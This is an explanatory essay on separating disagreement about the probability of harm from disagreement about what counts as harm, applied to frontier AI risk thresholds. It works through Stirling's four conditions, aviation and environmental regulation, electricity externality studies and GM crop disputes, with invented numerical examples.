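# Disagreement over What Counts as Harm, as Distinct from Probability, in Frontier AI Risk Thresholds

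## How does not knowing how likely a harm is differ from not agreeing what counts as harm?

A risk threshold is a limit on how much possible harm people will accept from an activity. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set such limits for decades, and the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have more recently begun to write their own. People who disagree about where a limit should lie, or whether a model has crossed it, may be having a probability dispute, in which they expect different outcomes or assign different odds to the same outcomes. Or they may be having a valuation dispute, in which they may expect the same outcomes but disagree about which are harms or how bad each one is. More evidence can in principle settle a probability dispute, but it may not help resolve a valuation dispute.

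Suppose two assessors are advising a company on whether to release a new model, and both accept the same forecast for the following year. It gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody uses the model in an attack that kills 1,000 people, and an 80 percent chance that employers use it to replace 200,000 office workers. One assessor recommends release because she counts only the deaths as harm and regards the layoffs as the kind of economic change that any useful technology brings. The other recommends against release because he thinks losing a livelihood is also a harm, though a far smaller one than death. A better forecast would not resolve their disagreement, which is about whether the layoffs count as harm.

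A little arithmetic shows how far apart this can put them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of likelihood and severity of harm. Severity here means how bad an assessor judges an outcome to be, on whatever scale the assessor uses. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply each outcome's probability (p) by its severity (s) and add up the results:

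expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

The assessor who counts only deaths gets 0.00001 × 1,000, or 0.01 expected deaths. If her colleague also counts lost jobs and rates each at a thousandth of a death, he adds 0.8 × 200,000 × 0.001, or 160. With a limit of one death or its equivalent, her total is a hundredth of the limit and his is about 160 times the limit, although both use the same probabilities. His total would exceed the limit at any rating above about a 160,000th of a death per job.

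### Where the limits appear

A risk threshold in the strict sense states the limit directly as a probability and a severity. In Koessler and colleagues' template, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A regulator can also set several thresholds, with lower permitted probabilities for larger death tolls.

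AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the company must add safeguards, such as the ability to guide someone towards a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk. But ability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many malicious people there are, what else they can do and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

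Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, policies that list the severe risks a developer tracks and set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one by June 2024, and at a summit in Seoul that year 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. To check the reasoning behind an AI company's risk estimates, a regulator could ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Other industries have long used safety cases.

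Somebody has to decide which outcomes these documents are meant to prevent. Koessler and colleagues list some of the judgments involved, such as how much to value a human life, future generations or the environment, and point out that companies already make them implicitly each time they release a model.

### A threshold with an undisputed harm

Commercial aviation's risk threshold works largely because nobody disputes what counts as harm. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft manufacturers, classifies a failure as "catastrophic" if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing normally belongs in this class. The average probability of a catastrophic failure must be on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less, and no single fault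 may be enough to cause it. The permitted probability rises as the severity falls: one in ten million for "hazardous" failures, one in 100,000 for "major" ones, which may injure passengers, and no limit for failures that only inconvenience them.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the one-in-a-billion figure comes from. The objective is less than one accident per ten million flight-hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each can account for at most a hundredth of that rate, or one accident per billion flight-hours (10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹).

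Engineers can dispute whether a design meets the figure by questioning the failure rates or whether two failures are independent. The FAA also warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is this improbable. These are all disputes about probability, and no manufacturer denies that a crash is a harm.

People agree partly because the rule is narrow. The guidance excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider, whereas deliberate misuse is one of the main worries about AI. Other rules cover aircraft noise, which airlines and residents see differently. The objective of one accident in ten million hours is a judgment about how much risk to accept, though few people now challenge it.

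### What "serious damage" asks for

Environmental law often has to manage without this kind of agreement. Its best-known rule for acting on incomplete knowledge is the precautionary principle. Under the version in Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a government may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, notes that more states have accepted this wording than any other, including sceptics of precaution such as the United States. Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, defends the principle, and much of the vocabulary for this subject is his.

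Scientific certainty depends on knowledge, such as how good the data are, whether the models agree, and whether anyone has run the right study, while seriousness depends on values. For example, a field trial could establish that a pesticide reduces the wild bees on a farm by a tenth, but no further trial would establish whether that loss is serious. That depends on what people want from the bees and what they would give up to keep them.

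Critics object that the precautionary principle doesn't specify how serious "serious" has to be. Stirling thinks this objection is sound only if someone presents the principle as a complete decision rule. Lawyers don't expect proportionality or cost-effectiveness to be complete rules either, and they use further methods to apply them. *The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal* (Stirling, 2003), an earlier paper written for Canada's nuclear waste management organisation, raises further questions about the same sentence of the Declaration, including how likely something must be before it is a "threat", how "cost" should be measured, and who bears that cost. The question about threats concerns probability and those about cost concern value, so a lawyer applying Principle 15 faces both kinds of question at once.

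Questions about how likely a harm is also involve some value judgments. How much evidence a regulator should require before acting depends on whether a needless ban or a mistaken approval would be worse, and Stirling holds that there is no uniquely scientific way to set the required level of proof. The distinction still holds, because what the evidence shows is a separate question from how much evidence to require.

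### Stirling's four conditions

Stirling arranges these problems in a two-by-two scheme. One axis is whether there is a sound basis for the probabilities, and the other is whether the possible outcomes are clear and agreed. The examples in the table are Stirling's.

| | Outcomes clear and agreed | Outcomes unclear or contested |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound basis for probabilities** | Risk: routine floods, transport safety, known diseases | Ambiguity: the impacts of energy sources, greenhouse scenarios, the concept of harm from genetically modified crops |
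| **No sound basis for probabilities** | Strict uncertainty: many carcinogens, floods under climate change | Ignorance: "mad cow disease", CFCs and the ozone hole, hormone-disrupting chemicals |

Risk, in this narrow sense, means that an assessor can list all the possible outcomes and give each one a well-founded probability. Routine floods qualify because long records show how often a river reaches a given height. The aviation limit also assumes this condition, which is why a manufacturer can use it in calculations.

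Under strict uncertainty, an idea that goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, people know all the possible outcomes and agree on the scale for measuring them, but have no sound basis for assigning probabilities. When a new pathogen appears, for example, everyone accepts the number of deaths as a measure, but epidemiologists may lack the data to estimate how likely each death toll is. Similarly, floods are as easy to measure as before, but in a changing climate old records are no longer a safe guide to how likely a flood of a given size is. Many frontier AI risks have the same problem. Koessler and colleagues observe that there are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates have to rest on modelling and expert judgment.

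Some statisticians deny that strict uncertainty exists because, on the Bayesian view, a probability can express a degree of belief, and anyone can state a degree of belief about anything. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities in these conditions but rejects presenting one of them as the single answer. Two careful forecasters may reach different figures with no evidence favoring either, and averaging the figures can hide that. His position still allows extensive use of probabilities, though critics sometimes respond to a broader claim than the one he makes.

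Stirling uses "ambiguity" to mean that people disagree about how to describe or value the outcomes, even though they may be quite confident that some effect will follow. In his account, the trouble with genetically modified crops was often that the parties meant different things by harm. The two assessors' disagreement is also a case of ambiguity, since they share a forecast but disagree about how to judge the layoffs.

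Ignorance means that nobody can fully describe either the outcomes or their probabilities, so surprise is possible. For example, the refrigerants called CFCs turned out to destroy the ozone layer, and "mad cow disease" turned out to be linked to a fatal brain disease in people. Stirling argues that regulators in cases like these failed to anticipate the possibility, rather than merely underestimating its probability. An assessor cannot assign a probability to an outcome that nobody has identified.

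Real cases seldom fit only one of the four conditions. Stirling expects the conditions to occur together and calls his scheme a heuristic, not a taxonomy. In *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment* (2014), Johansen and Rausand object that his account of ambiguity implies that an analyst could describe other situations objectively and in only one way, and they doubt that such situations exist. This objection could also be made against the condition he labels "risk". The aviation example supports it, because severity causes no trouble there only because everyone ranks a crash the same way. But Stirling can accept this, since he writes in the 2012 paper that how people regard a body of knowledge is inherently subjective. The "risk" condition then covers the cases in which nobody happens to disagree.

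People also have to settle what counts as harm before they can estimate how likely it is. The European Food Safety Authority advises its assessors, in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), that they cannot quantify uncertainty about a question that is not well defined. The question "How likely is this model to cause serious harm?" is not well defined. If one expert answers 1 percent and another 20 percent, they may disagree about the world, or the second may have had a longer list of harms in mind. Johansen and Rausand call a statement with two possible readings linguistic ambiguity. Agreeing on definitions partly solves the problem by making the two forecasts comparable, but it does not show that the agreed definition covers the right harms.

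### Disputes that outlast the event

Strict uncertainty about an event ends once everybody knows whether it happened, but ambiguity can continue. Stirling says explicitly that ambiguity applies to outcomes that have already occurred. Suppose that a year after the release, there has been no attack, and employers have replaced 200,000 office workers, as the forecast said they probably would. The two assessors read the same employment figures and still disagree about whether the release did any harm. Some factual questions might remain, such as how many of those workers would have lost their jobs anyway. A rough way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart is to ask whether the disagreement could continue after such questions were answered, as it could here.

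American planners at the Tennessee Valley Authority developed cost-benefit analysis in the 1930s specifically to appraise dams. *Empowering Designs* (Stirling, Leach and colleagues, 2007) recounts how critics have since attacked both its forecasts and what it treats as a cost. People can still disagree about whether a dam's benefits outweigh its costs decades after it was built, when the reservoir is full and the villages are gone.

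Stirling lists seven things that people dispute when they disagree about what counts as harm: the selection, partitioning, bounding, measurement, prioritisation, interpretation and aggregation of different forms of benefit or harm. He gives no examples, but dams and the practice of safety regulators provide them.

Selection is the choice of which effects to consider. Analysts of dams could easily count direct financial costs and benefits, but often neglected changes in cultural identity or in relations between men and women. According to Stirling and colleagues, researchers did not properly document the social and environmental effects of dams until the 1980s and 1990s.

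Partitioning, the division of harm into categories, can change whether an activity meets a risk limit. American rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues report that a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together replaced them. Although the totals are nearly equal, a launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and none from the other two would have failed the old test but would pass the new one.

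Bounding sets the area and period within which a harm counts. US nuclear regulators consider people within one mile of a plant when they set the limit for individual risk, and within 50 miles when they set the limit for societal risk. For AI, Koessler and colleagues consider a period of 12 months, which would suit the business cycle but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They also describe a threshold limited to harms that stem directly from an AI system's development, deployment or use. It would cover harm caused by malicious users but not harm to workers whom AI displaces. A company that adopted this threshold would settle the two assessors' argument by definition, in favour of release.

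Measuring harm means choosing a unit. Risk assessors often count deaths, sometimes with illness added, and cost-benefit analysts convert effects into money. Stirling objects that such units capture only a minority of the effects of energy production, which also include noise, soil erosion and damage to the look of a landscape. Dams raise the same problem when they destroy livelihoods that were never part of a market and so have no price. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI regulators might start with fatalities because these are easy to count, but warn them not to neglect discrimination or disinformation just because those are hard to measure.

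Prioritisation concerns how much weight each harm receives once it is on the list. Stirling asks what expertise could settle the relative importance of injury and illness, of harm to adults and to children, or of present and future generations. Weights can also be set without anyone choosing them. For example, using market values in a cost-benefit analysis of a dam gives irrigated land more weight than common land, and men's economic activity more weight than women's.

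People can agree on an effect but interpret it differently. For example, a planner and a family that has to leave its village for a reservoir can agree on how many families will be displaced. The planner may see the move as a loss that the gain to the nation outweighs, while the family may see it as a violation of its rights that a larger gain to other people does not make acceptable. Similarly, many people judge deaths differently depending on whether the victims chose the danger or had it imposed on them.

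Aggregation combines everything into one result. The usual practice of discounting, which gives future costs less weight than present ones, can shrink a distant harm almost to nothing. To show how far results can diverge, Stirling reproduces a comparison of 63 studies of the environmental and health costs of eight ways of generating electricity. The figures for any one technology varied by several orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that even the ranking of the technologies was unclear. He takes this variation as evidence of ambiguity, and much of it probably is, but the comparison does not separate differences in valuation from differences in factual assumptions about emissions or accidents.

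Stirling's theoretical argument about aggregation rests on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent social ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. The conditions are that an option everybody prefers to another must rank above it, that the order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and that no one person may dictate the result. Stirling concludes that no analysis can produce a uniquely rational balance of harms in a society whose members have different values. A society can still choose a method, but people who dislike the result can reasonably question that method, and the society cannot answer them by pointing to the calculation.

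### Adverse, or tolerable?

The International Risk Governance Council, which advises on how to handle risks, distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity, as summarised by Johansen and Rausand. Ambiguity is interpretative when people read the same assessment results differently, for example when they disagree about whether an outcome is adverse. It is normative when they disagree about whether a risk is tolerable, given who bears it, who benefits and what seems fair. The dispute over the layoffs is interpretative. If a third assessor agreed that only the deaths count and accepted the figure of 0.01, but still judged the risk too high, the disagreement with the first assessor would be normative.

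Safety limits in other industries show that regulators who agree an outcome is a harm can still differ widely on how much risk of it to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people. The limit was one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain and one in 100 billion, or 100,000 times stricter, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Part of the gap may reflect the activities' different benefits and the different costs of making them safer, rather than a difference between British and Swiss values.

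Johansen and Rausand find the Council's two categories vague and hard to keep apart, because either kind of ambiguity can give rise to the other. Someone who thinks it unfair to resettle villagers so that a city can have electricity may, for that reason, call the resettlement a harm rather than a cost of the project. They also argue that tolerability depends on everything else at stake in a decision, so it involves more than ambiguity. The criticism is fair, and it is a reason to use the categories more as two questions to ask people who disagree than as a way to classify them. A company told only to "release it" can't tell whether the speaker thinks the outcome isn't bad or thinks it is bad but worth accepting.

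Economists and decision theorists use the word "ambiguity" for nearly the opposite condition. Their usage follows Daniel Ellsberg, whose best-known example has two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they have to pick, and economists call this ambiguity aversion. Everyone in the example agrees on what winning and losing are worth, and only the probability is unknown. Ambiguity in this sense is close to what Stirling calls strict uncertainty, so the finding that people dislike it does not show how they behave when they cannot agree on what counts as harm.

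## Can disputes about values be separated from disputes about probabilities?

The disagreement between the two assessors about layoffs was easy to diagnose because they had already accepted the same forecast. Most people who argue over a threshold have not done so, and one of them may both expect more misuse than the other and mind it more. It can still help to assign both parties the same probabilities and ask each for a decision. If they now agree, their disagreement was about probabilities. If they still disagree, the cause is something other than the forecast, usually a valuation dispute.

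The American philosopher Charles Stevenson made much the same distinction in the 1940s between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, he thought that science can normally settle disagreements in belief, and that doing so can help settle disagreements in attitude, but that people who agree on all the facts may still have an ethical dispute. He also held that attitudes determine which beliefs are worth arguing about. For example, someone who doesn't regard an outcome as a harm has little reason to care how likely it is.

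Policy analysts often use the term "deep uncertainty" for both kinds of disagreement. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term planning for the RAND research institute, defines it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probability distributions for the key variables, or how to value the outcomes. A person who calls a risk deeply uncertain may therefore mean that nobody can forecast it, or that everybody can forecast it but they disagree about whether it matters. RAND's web page on the method, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, includes how to value outcomes in its definition, but a shorter definition in a set of slides by Lempert leaves it out.

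The 2003 study also came close to running the test on a computer. The team listed uncertainties about the future separately from the measures people would use to rank outcomes. It then used different measures, such as a human-development index for the richer countries and a "green" measure for the whole world, to score the same strategies over the same range of futures. When a strategy does well on one measure and badly on another in the same future, the difference comes from the values built into the measures.

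### A worked example

Suppose that a company has to decide whether to release a model, and two assessors, A and B, each apply the expected-harm formula, with k standing for each outcome:

R = Σ pₖsₖ

The company will release the model only if the total, R, is no more than 0.1. The assessors consider two outcomes. One is an attack with mass casualties. The other is covert mass persuasion, in which somebody uses the model to shift the opinions of millions of people who don't know that anyone is trying to. All the numbers are invented.

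| Outcome | Probability (A and B) | Severity (A) | Severity (B) | Risk (A) | Risk (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty event | 0.0001 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Covert mass persuasion | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Total | | | | 0.01 | 1.01 |

A puts the model at a tenth of the limit and passes it, while B puts it at ten times the limit and fails it. They agree on every probability, so their dispute is about how to value the outcomes.

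Evidence about the probability of covert persuasion cannot change A's verdict, because even certain persuasion would add 1 × 0 to her total. Evidence about the attack could change it, since she would fail the model if the attack's probability rose above 0.001. B's verdict does depend on the probability of persuasion, p. His total is 0.01 + 5p, which stays within the limit as long as p is 0.018 or below. If a new study convinced both assessors that p was only 0.01, B's total would fall to 0.06 and both would pass the model. They would still disagree about whether covert persuasion is a harm, but the company could release the model without resolving that disagreement.

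The test's result therefore depends on which probabilities the parties receive. At 0.2 they disagree about the decision, and at 0.01 they don't. It is better to try a range of probabilities and report where the disagreement begins, which here is just above 0.018. If all the credible forecasts lie below that point, the company need not argue about values before it acts. If they all lie above it, further forecasting will not settle the disagreement.

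### When people disagree about both

Now suppose A puts the probability of covert persuasion at 0.01 and B puts it at 0.2, while their severities remain 0 and 5. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0 for A and 1.0 for B, so the gap (A minus B) is −1.0. How much of that gap comes from the difference in probability?

One way to find out is to start from B's figure and turn it into A's in two steps. Changing the probability first and the severity second gives

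pA·sA − pB·sB = (pA − pB)·sB + (sA − sB)·pA

and changing the severity first gives

pA·sA − pB·sB = (pA − pB)·sA + (sA − sB)·pB

Averaging the two lines treats the assessors symmetrically:

pA·sA − pB·sB = (pA − pB)(sA + sB)/2 + (sA − sB)(pA + pB)/2

The first term on the right is the probability part, the difference in probability multiplied by the average severity. The second is the valuation part, the difference in severity multiplied by the average probability, and the two add up exactly to the gap. In the example, the probability part is (0.01 − 0.2) × 2.5, or −0.475, and the valuation part is (0 − 5) × 0.105, or −0.525. With several outcomes, an analyst calculates both parts for each outcome and adds them up. The mass-casualty event contributes nothing to either part, because A and B agree about it.

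Demographers have used this algebra since 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa applied it to differences in death rates between populations. Sauerberg (2026) used it in *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* to study eight countries between 1990 and 2019. Men gained more years of life expectancy than women in seven of them. In Spain and Poland, the entire gap arose because men started from higher mortality, where the same proportional improvement adds more years. Without the split, people would usually take the gap to mean that men's death rates had improved faster.

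The averaging is only a convention, and in the example it hides how much the result depends on which factor changes first. If the probability changes first, the parts are −0.95 for probability and −0.05 for severity, and the dispute looks almost entirely like one about probability. If the severity changes first, the parts are 0 for probability and −1.0 for severity, and it looks entirely like one about values. The results differ because each order assigns the joint effect of changing both factors to a different factor, and here that effect is 0.95, nearly as large as the gap. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) makes the same point about a method economists use, which gives the whole joint effect to one factor or the other.

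The choice of reference group can even reverse a conclusion. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied intensive-care patients with a raised heart rate, among whom the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to men's death rate. With men as the reference group, the same differences subtracted 0.7 points, though that figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With ordinary regression, at least one component of the gap changed sign in 27 of 139 subsets of the records, but in only two at the 5 percent significance level. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to report both versions rather than average them, because an average conceals any conflict between the two.

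The same reversal can happen with risk totals. If A also thought the mass-casualty event was twice as likely as B does, the probability part would be +0.01 using A's severities and −0.94 using B's. An analyst who reports that a dispute is "48 percent about probability" should also give both unaveraged figures.

Asking which changes would alter the decision is often more useful. B would pass the model if he adopted either A's probability, which would make his total 0.06, or A's severity, which would make it 0.01. A would fail it only if she adopted both of B's numbers. Someone who wants the company to release the model therefore has to persuade B about either the forecast or the values, while someone who wants to stop the release has to persuade A about both.

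The parties can also still disagree after the test because they tolerate different amounts of risk. Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, recall that before the first atomic bomb test, someone calculated a nonzero chance that the explosion would destroy the Earth's atmosphere. Two physicists could have accepted that number, agreed that no outcome could be worse, and still disagreed about whether to go ahead. The formula would give the same result for both of them, so anyone who uses the test should also compare how severe each party considers the outcome before concluding that they disagree about harm.

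### Only different utility functions?

A decision theorist might find the distinction unremarkable. In the standard theory, a rational person has a probability function, which describes what she expects, and a utility function, which describes how much she wants each outcome. She chooses the option with the highest expected utility. On this view, A and B have different utility functions, much as one person prefers tea and another coffee.

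This description is accurate and already separates probability from value. But the theory only covers what each assessor should choose given her own utilities. A company has to write one limit and one set of severities for everybody, and the theory provides no way to decide whose utilities to use. Stirling points out that even the most optimistic proponents of rational choice theory admit they have no effective way to compare how strongly different people prefer things, and Arrow's theorem limits what anyone can do with rankings alone.

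B's figure of 1.0 for covert persuasion is the product of a probability of 0.2 and a severity of 5, but a probability of 0.01 and a severity of 100 would give the same figure. A regulator who knows only this total, or only that B rejected the model, can't tell whether B thinks persuasion is likely or thinks it is terrible, and so can't tell whether a better forecast would change B's mind. Committees lose the information needed for the test when they record only a vote or a rating of "high" and don't give the probability and severity separately.

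### Facts inside severity scores

Severity scores seldom reflect values alone. Suppose A gave covert persuasion a zero because she thinks people soon drift back to their old opinions. She would give a severity of 50 to a campaign that changed who governed a country, but she thinks no campaign could. B agrees that a campaign with no lasting effect scores 0 and one that changes a government scores 50, but he gave covert persuasion a 5 because he assumed that one campaign in ten changes a government (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5). Their scores differ because they disagree about probabilities rather than values, and research on the effects of such campaigns could settle the dispute.

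Assessors can fix this by describing outcomes in enough detail that their factual assumptions affect the probabilities and not the severities. Instead of "covert mass persuasion", they could list "persuasion that fades" and "persuasion that changes a government". If both assessors again assign a probability of 0.2 to a campaign of any kind, B's probability for the second outcome is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, and A's is zero. Both give it a severity of 50. The gap is still −1.0, but under the formula, all of it now comes from the difference in probability.

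Sometimes a disagreement remains after this process. B might say that manipulating people without their knowledge wrongs them even if none of them changes an opinion, and A might disagree. Describing the consequences in more detail would not resolve that. A and B can find out how much of their dispute is of this kind only by going through the process, so until then it is safer to treat "valuation dispute" as a provisional diagnosis.

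Values also affect factual judgments, as when a regulator decides how much evidence to require. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, imagines an opponent of apple juice who tells a "science court", a panel that judges factual claims, that drinking five gallons a year is harmful. The defenders of apple juice can hardly prove that it has no effect, so the panel must decide how much evidence to require. This is a good reason to doubt that experts can provide a value-free probability. The fixed-probability test works without one, because it involves stipulating a number for the sake of argument and then asking what each party would do if it were true.

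### Probabilities for moral views

The distinction would seem to disappear if people could also assign probabilities to values. A person can be unsure which moral view is right, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* notes that a moral problem can be personal as well as a matter between people. One proposal is to assign probabilities to moral views and average their verdicts accordingly, as one would with competing forecasts.

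This can change a decision based on the shared forecast of 0.2. Suppose A is 90 percent confident in her view that covert persuasion has a severity of 0, and gives a 10 percent chance to B's view that it has a severity of 5. Her expected severity is then 0.5, and her total is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.11. She would have to fail the model, even though she thinks B is probably wrong. The same would be true if she had any confidence above 9 percent in B's view.

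This method is reasonable for one person or company that is unsure which moral view is right. It doesn't settle a dispute between people, because they can have different degrees of confidence in the moral views. If B is 90 percent sure of his own view, his total is 0.91, which is still far from A's. After a year, records might show how often covert persuasion had occurred, but not which view of it was correct. Smith and Stern distinguish quantities that have a definite but unknown value from quantities that have no definite value, and they put differences over how desirable an outcome is in the second group. Some philosophers would object that moral questions have true answers. Even if they do, there is no agreed way to check them, so the two assessors could not wait for an observation to settle their dispute.

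The method needs a common scale for different moral views, but a view on which covert manipulation violates a right may not supply a number. An extreme view can also dominate the result even if it is given a very small probability. If A gave a probability of one in a thousand to a view on which persuasion has a severity of 5,000, that view alone would add 5 to her expected severity, as much as if she were certain that B was right. It therefore makes sense to keep the two kinds of probability separate, fixing those about what will happen and letting each party decide how confident to be about values.

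### No common list, no common scale

The formula requires both assessors to rate the same outcomes. Suppose A never considered covert persuasion, so her list has no row for it. To compare her with B, an analyst has to supply the missing numbers. He could give her B's probability and a severity of 0, which makes the whole gap of −1.0 a matter of values, or B's severity and a probability of 0, which makes it a matter of probability. Her total is the same either way, so the split is only the analyst's guess. He can fix this by combining the two lists and asking each assessor for the missing numbers, but that won't help with outcomes nobody has thought of, the condition Stirling calls ignorance.

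Putting their severity scores on a common scale is harder. A and B both gave the mass-casualty event a severity of 100, so B's score of 5 for covert persuasion means he thinks it is a twentieth as bad. But B may mind the attack only half as much as A does. Each of his units would then be worth half of hers, and his 5 should count as 2.5 on her scale. The valuation part of their disagreement would shrink accordingly, but no measurement could show whether the correction was right. Some people, like the family that regards its removal for a reservoir as a violation of its rights, would refuse to give any number.

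These points are a sound objection to using the formula widely. An analyst should use it to split a gap only where the parties have agreed on the list of outcomes and on at least one outcome that fixes the scale. The fixed-probability test requires only a shared description of what might happen and a yes or no from each party on the decision. If the family and the dam's planner accept the same forecast and still disagree about building the dam, something other than the forecast divides them, and neither has had to score any outcomes to show it.

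### Sixty-three studies of electricity

Economists who value the side effects of power generation all measure them in money, but they don't all count the same harms. *Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation* (Sundqvist and Soderholm, 2002) compares 63 studies, and Stirling uses this comparison as evidence of ambiguity. The studies estimate external costs, the costs that a power producer imposes on other people without paying for them, such as illness from air pollution. The results below are in US cents per kilowatt-hour at 1998 prices.

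| Technology | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0.004 | 6.38 | 67.72 |
| Oil | 0.03 | 9.11 | 39.93 |
| Gas | 0.003 | 2.62 | 13.22 |
| Nuclear | 0.0003 | 0.81 | 64.45 |
| Hydro | 0 | 0.32 | 26.26 |
| Wind | 0 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Solar | 0 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| Biomass | 0 | 2.68 | 22.09 |

The cheapest new coal and gas plants at the time could generate electricity for 2.5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the external costs of coal were either trivial or many times the cost of the electricity, depending on the study.

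Part of this spread comes from differences between the plants studied, not from disagreement. The assumed emissions of one air pollutant from coal differed by a factor of 19 between an estimate for the south-eastern United States and one for an old plant in Britain, and both figures could be correct. The number of people living downwind also varies by site.

Other differences are factual disputes, for instance over dose-response functions, which estimate how much illness a given amount of pollution causes. Still others are about values. The European Commission's ExternE project at first priced each death from air pollution at a fixed sum, then switched to pricing the years of life lost, which reduced the value of some deaths by up to a factor of 100. The project's middle estimate for damage from carbon dioxide was 1.73 cents per kilowatt-hour if future costs were discounted at 3 percent a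 year and 4.32 cents at 1 percent. The emissions were the same in both cases, so this difference comes from how much weight the future receives. (Smith and Stern use the discount rate as an example of a quantity with no single correct value.)

Researchers also disagreed about what to count. One study of hydropower included reindeer herding and fish, another included fur trapping, and a third counted only effects on health and the climate. An influential German study from 1988 counted uranium depletion and public spending on research as external costs of nuclear power, and together they made up more than 80 percent of its lower estimate. Sundqvist and Soderholm think that including depletion was a mistake, partly because of how economists define an external cost and partly because resource prices had fallen over time, while the study's theory implied that they would rise. The dispute over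 this one entry was therefore about both what counts as a cost and how resource prices would change.

Stirling sees overlaps that could support almost any ranking of the technologies, but Sundqvist and Soderholm tentatively conclude that coal and oil have the highest external costs and that wind, solar and hydropower tend to have the lowest. They add that this pattern remained after a statistical analysis accounted for the method used, the country's income and whether a study covered the whole fuel cycle. Stirling is right about the extremes, since the lowest estimate for coal is below the median for wind. However, the median for coal is about 20 times the median for wind and well above even the highest estimate for wind, so the bulk of the estimates supports Sundqvist and Soderholm. Many of the studies used the same methods, though, so their agreement on a ranking may partly reflect shared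 choices about which harms to include and how to price them.

The published totals cannot show how much of the spread comes from values, for the same reason that B's total cannot show why he rejected the model. To find out, an analyst would have to take each study's estimates of emissions, illnesses and deaths and price them all in the same way. Any remaining differences would come from the plants and the factual assumptions. The analyst could then price one study's physical estimates using each of the other studies' values to see how much the values alone could change the result.

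## What did regulators of genetically modified crops disagree about?

Regulators usually have to give reasons for accepting or rejecting a product, so it is easier to see why they disagree than it was with the 63 electricity studies. In Europe's long argument over genetically modified (GM) crops, governments often expected the same effect but disagreed about whether it counted as environmental harm.

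An early case began in 1994, when the company Plant Genetic Systems applied to sell a genetically modified oilseed rape (canola) throughout the EU. An added gene let the plant survive glufosinate, a herbicide that kills nearly all other plants, so a farmer could spray the whole field and leave only the crop standing. But oilseed rape can cross with some of its wild relatives, and the seeds it drops can sprout among later crops. Both could leave a farmer with weeds that glufosinate would not kill.

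*Precautionary uncertainty* (Levidow, 2001) describes how governments responded. The company called the likelihood of the gene reaching wild relatives "extremely low" and the consequences "negligible", since farmers could remove such weeds by machine or with another chemical. Britain, which assessed the application first, agreed and classed tolerant weeds as "an agricultural problem", not an environmental risk. One British adviser said, "A weed is not a problem if you can control it." France's advisory committee classed the weeds as "socio-economic consequences". It thought them serious enough to recommend approval for only five years, but the French government supported approval with no further controls.

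Denmark objected to the crop because it might encourage farmers to use more herbicide, and Danes drink groundwater. Austria objected because it saw organic farming as the model for its future. Both countries also asked for more evidence about how readily the crop would cross with weeds, so part of their objection was about probability.

Under the fixed-probability test, much of the dispute would have remained even if all four governments had accepted that tolerant weeds were certain to appear. Britain could still have approved the crop because it argued that farmers had other chemicals to use, while Denmark could still have objected because it was worried about those chemicals. Britain had in effect given the weeds a severity near zero, and Levidow notes that judging them acceptable made it less important to predict them.

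Germans disagreed even more sharply about a similar effect. Environmental groups called accidental crossing between the crop and other plants an unacceptable risk, while the national regulator welcomed it as a chance to learn from commercial planting.

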